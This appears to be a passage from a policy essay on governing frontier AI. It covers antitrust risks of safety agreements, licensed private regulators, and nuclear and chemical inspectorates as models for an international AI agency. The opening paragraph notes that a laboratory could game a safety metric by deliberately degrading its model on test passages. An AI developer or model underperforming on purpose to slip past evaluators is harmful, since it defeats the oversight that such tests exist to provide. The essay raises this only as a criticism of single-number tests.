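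A laboratory could also cheat by making its model slightly worse at predicting the test passages. Auditors might catch this by using secret passages, but they could not object to the reinforcement learning, because it would break no rule. Kaplan's criticism is convincing, and it applies to some extent to any single number. A broad set of tests would be harder to game, but someone would have to choose the tests and decide how much each counted. If the largest laboratories did this, they could choose tests that suited their own models.

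### When a safety agreement becomes a cartel

Competitors who agree not to improve their products may break antitrust law, even if they mean well. Suppose three laboratories each plan to spend $10 billion on a more capable model, mainly to take customers from one another. If they agree to stop at the present level, they save a total of $30 billion and keep their customers without offering anything better. If newcomers must respect the same limit, none can overtake the three. The agreement might still be worth having if the next model would be dangerous, but the companies would profit even if that model were safe.

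American courts have been wary of accepting safety as a justification for such agreements. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that a professional society of engineers could not justify banning its members from competing on price by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. A limit on dangerous AI capabilities is easier to defend because it targets the hazard itself, but companies could not be sure that a court would agree.

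A joint safety programme can also become an agreement to do less. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of using their joint research on pollution control to delay introducing the equipment. The companies settled without admitting the charge. The signers of the White House accord have promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they may be tempted to adopt the existing practices of the least careful among them.

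Antitrust law can also be misused for political ends. In 2019 the Justice Department investigated four carmakers that had agreed with California to cut emissions by more than the Trump administration wanted. It dropped the case within months, but the investigation may have made other companies wary of opposing the administration. AI laboratories that rely on officials to overlook a possible antitrust violation would likewise have a reason to please those officials. Congress could reduce this risk with a narrow exemption for published agreements about specified dangers, provided that companies outside an agreement could challenge it.

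### Licensed private regulators

Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has a more demanding plan for private oversight, developed with Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, calls it a "regulatory market". For biological weapons, it might work like this:

1. The government sets a required outcome. For example, a model must not make it easier for a terrorist group to build a biological weapon than existing tools already do.
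2. Private regulators work out technical rules and tests, and get a government licence if their methods achieve the outcome.
3. Every developer must sign up with one of these regulators and follow its rules.
4. The government monitors the results and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that fails.

Dean Ball proposes private auditors who would check whether companies followed their own plans. Hadfield's regulators would have more responsibility. Elected officials would decide how much risk was acceptable, and private experts would work out how to measure and reduce it. Hadfield expects competition to attract investment in testing methods that governments could not develop alone.

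The closest existing body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission must approve its rules. But it has no competitors, and Hadfield notes that some scholars think it has come to resemble a government agency.

If laboratories could choose their regulator, they would have some protection against spite, because a laboratory that one regulator treated unfairly could move to another. But a reckless laboratory could also choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield replies that a lenient regulator would lose all its customers if the government revoked its licence, and that competing regulators would have a reason to report it. Hadfield thinks private regulators are probably no more likely to be captured than public ones, but accepts that the whole plan depends on the government's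 ability to supervise the private regulators.

Credit rating agencies are a discouraging precedent. Before 2008, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated the bundles of mortgages they sold, and could take their business elsewhere if they disliked a rating. The official commission on the financial crisis found that Moody's had given its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006. Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of them.

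More competition doesn't seem to have helped. The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share in corporate bond ratings, the two larger agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting defaults.

A 2006 law let the government register the rating agencies but forbade it to regulate their methods. Hadfield's plan adds a safeguard by having the government withdraw the licences of private regulators with poor results. But those results may come too late. Suppose a strict regulator approves work with a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster each year, and a lenient one approves work with a 1 per cent chance. After ten years, the chance of a clean record is about 99 per cent for the strict regulator and 90 per cent for the lenient one.

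A government that waited for disasters would therefore rarely learn which regulators were lenient. It would have to judge them by tests and near misses instead, which takes much of the expertise it lacks. This problem is worse for research limits than for products, because products have users who may notice that something is wrong.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a partial remedy. Esther Duflo and three other economists studied auditors who measured factory pollution. When factories chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories they audited polluted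 less.

Assigning regulators to laboratories at random would stop laboratories from choosing a lenient one, but it would also stop a laboratory that had criticized its regulator from leaving a spiteful one. The law could let a laboratory appeal to a second regulator, also chosen at random, who would see the first one's reasons. Regulators might still be lenient with the whole industry if they hoped to work for it later.

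### Nuclear and chemical inspectors

An international inspectorate answers to many governments, so no single president can order it to punish a critic. The most relevant examples are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

| Question | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
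| Who governs it? | A board of 35 states; 13 hold seats largely because of their nuclear technology, and the members elect the other 22 | A council of 41 states from every region, with some seats for those with large chemical industries |
| Who can start an unusual inspection? | The agency's own staff can request a "special inspection" | Any member state can demand a "challenge inspection" |
| Who can stop it? | The inspected state can withhold agreement, though the board can declare access urgent and essential | Three-quarters of the council can vote to stop it within 12 hours |
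| What if a state breaks the rules? | The board reports it to the UN Security Council | Members can suspend its rights and refer grave cases to the UN |

In 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two sites in North Korea. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It later built nuclear weapons. The agency had correctly identified inconsistencies in North Korea's declarations, but it could not force the country to allow the inspection.

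The OPCW's challenge inspections are stronger on paper but, as Scher notes, have never been used. A government that demands one may have to reveal how its spies learned of a suspicious site. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish, and the accused state may retaliate by demanding an inspection in return. The United States has publicly accused other members of breaking the convention but has never requested a challenge inspection.

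Routine inspections have worked much better because nobody has to make an accusation. By 2023, OPCW inspectors had verified the destruction of all chemical weapons that members had declared. An AI inspectorate could similarly inspect data centres chosen at random, and its own staff could start extra inspections when their measurements did not match a state's declaration.

Its staff would also need protection from powerful members. In 2002 the United States campaigned to remove the OPCW's first director-general, José Bustani, whom it accused of mismanagement. Bustani said the United States wanted him out because he was trying to bring Iraq into the convention, which could have weakened the American case for war. The members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international labour tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful the next year and awarded him compensation, but he had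 already been replaced.

### Proposals for an AI agency

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would check whether each country regulated frontier training properly. It would also promote research and help spread the benefits, as the IAEA does with nuclear energy. States whose rules the agency had not certified could not import advanced chips. Belfield points out that these chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment. Each type of export-controlled nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

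The threat of losing access to chips would give the agency far more leverage than a declaration could. But countries that make the chips would also gain leverage, and could press the agency to refuse certification to a state they disliked. Belfield's plan also assumes that progress depends mainly on ever more computing power. The agency could police huge training runs but would miss many small experiments.

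Governments are far from agreeing to this. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The alerts could still help laboratories avoid repeating one another's accidents.

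Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). A year is probably enough time to agree on a statement of principles but not to set up an inspectorate. The American position is a serious obstacle. At a summit in India in February, the US delegation spoke of rejecting global governance in favour of national sovereignty over AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

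Singapore has proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety, according to The Straits Times. In a framework convention, states usually agree on general duties before negotiating specific limits. This worked for the ozone layer. The 1985 Vienna Convention required no cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals, but the Montreal Protocol required them two years later. The approach has worked much less well for climate change, where the cuts cost more and governments disagreed about who should make them. AI looks more like climate change, because the leading countries expect to gain so much from continuing to develop it.

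### Countries without frontier laboratories

Developing countries have asked at the UN for a bigger say in the future of AI. Their claim is strong if a dangerous experiment in California or Beijing could kill people in Lagos. People in Lagos cannot vote for the American president or sue a Chinese laboratory, so an international body may offer their only formal way to object. They also stand to benefit from research that a limit would block, such as work on cheaper medicines.

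If every state had one vote, states that host no frontier laboratory could vote for a halt with little loss to their own industry, and might trade their votes for aid or chips. But a body run by the states with laboratories could repeat the inequality of the nuclear system, in which the five recognised nuclear powers do not have to accept the inspections that other members must. Inspectors of frontier AI would have very little to inspect if they could not enter American or Chinese laboratories. If punishment depended on the Security Council, the United States and China could veto any action against themselves.

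The Montreal Protocol's voting rule is a useful compromise. When its members vote to tighten the limits, they need a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries and most of the others. An AI agency could require separate majorities of the states with frontier laboratories and the states without them. Neither group could then impose a limit on the other, though either could block a necessary one.

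### How the three compare

| | Companies | Licensed private regulators | International body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Executives' promises; the public has no vote | An elected government sets the outcomes and grants the licences | States' consent, including that of dictatorships |
| Expertise | Highest, since they build the models | Potentially high, if laboratories give them access | Depends on the experts and access that states provide |
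| Capture risk | Very high, because the industry polices itself | High if developers choose and pay their regulator | Lower from companies, higher from powerful states |
| Means of appeal | A board committee; an antitrust suit for an excluded competitor | Another regulator, the licensing office or a court | Usually only through one's own government |

Private regulators would probably offer an AI researcher the best protection from a hostile US official, provided that a court could stop officials from revoking a regulator's licence out of spite. An international body could help by testing the researcher's model separately, since foreign inspectors would have little reason to share the official's grudge. But the researcher's laboratory would have to show the inspectors some of its secrets, and the official could block that on national security grounds.
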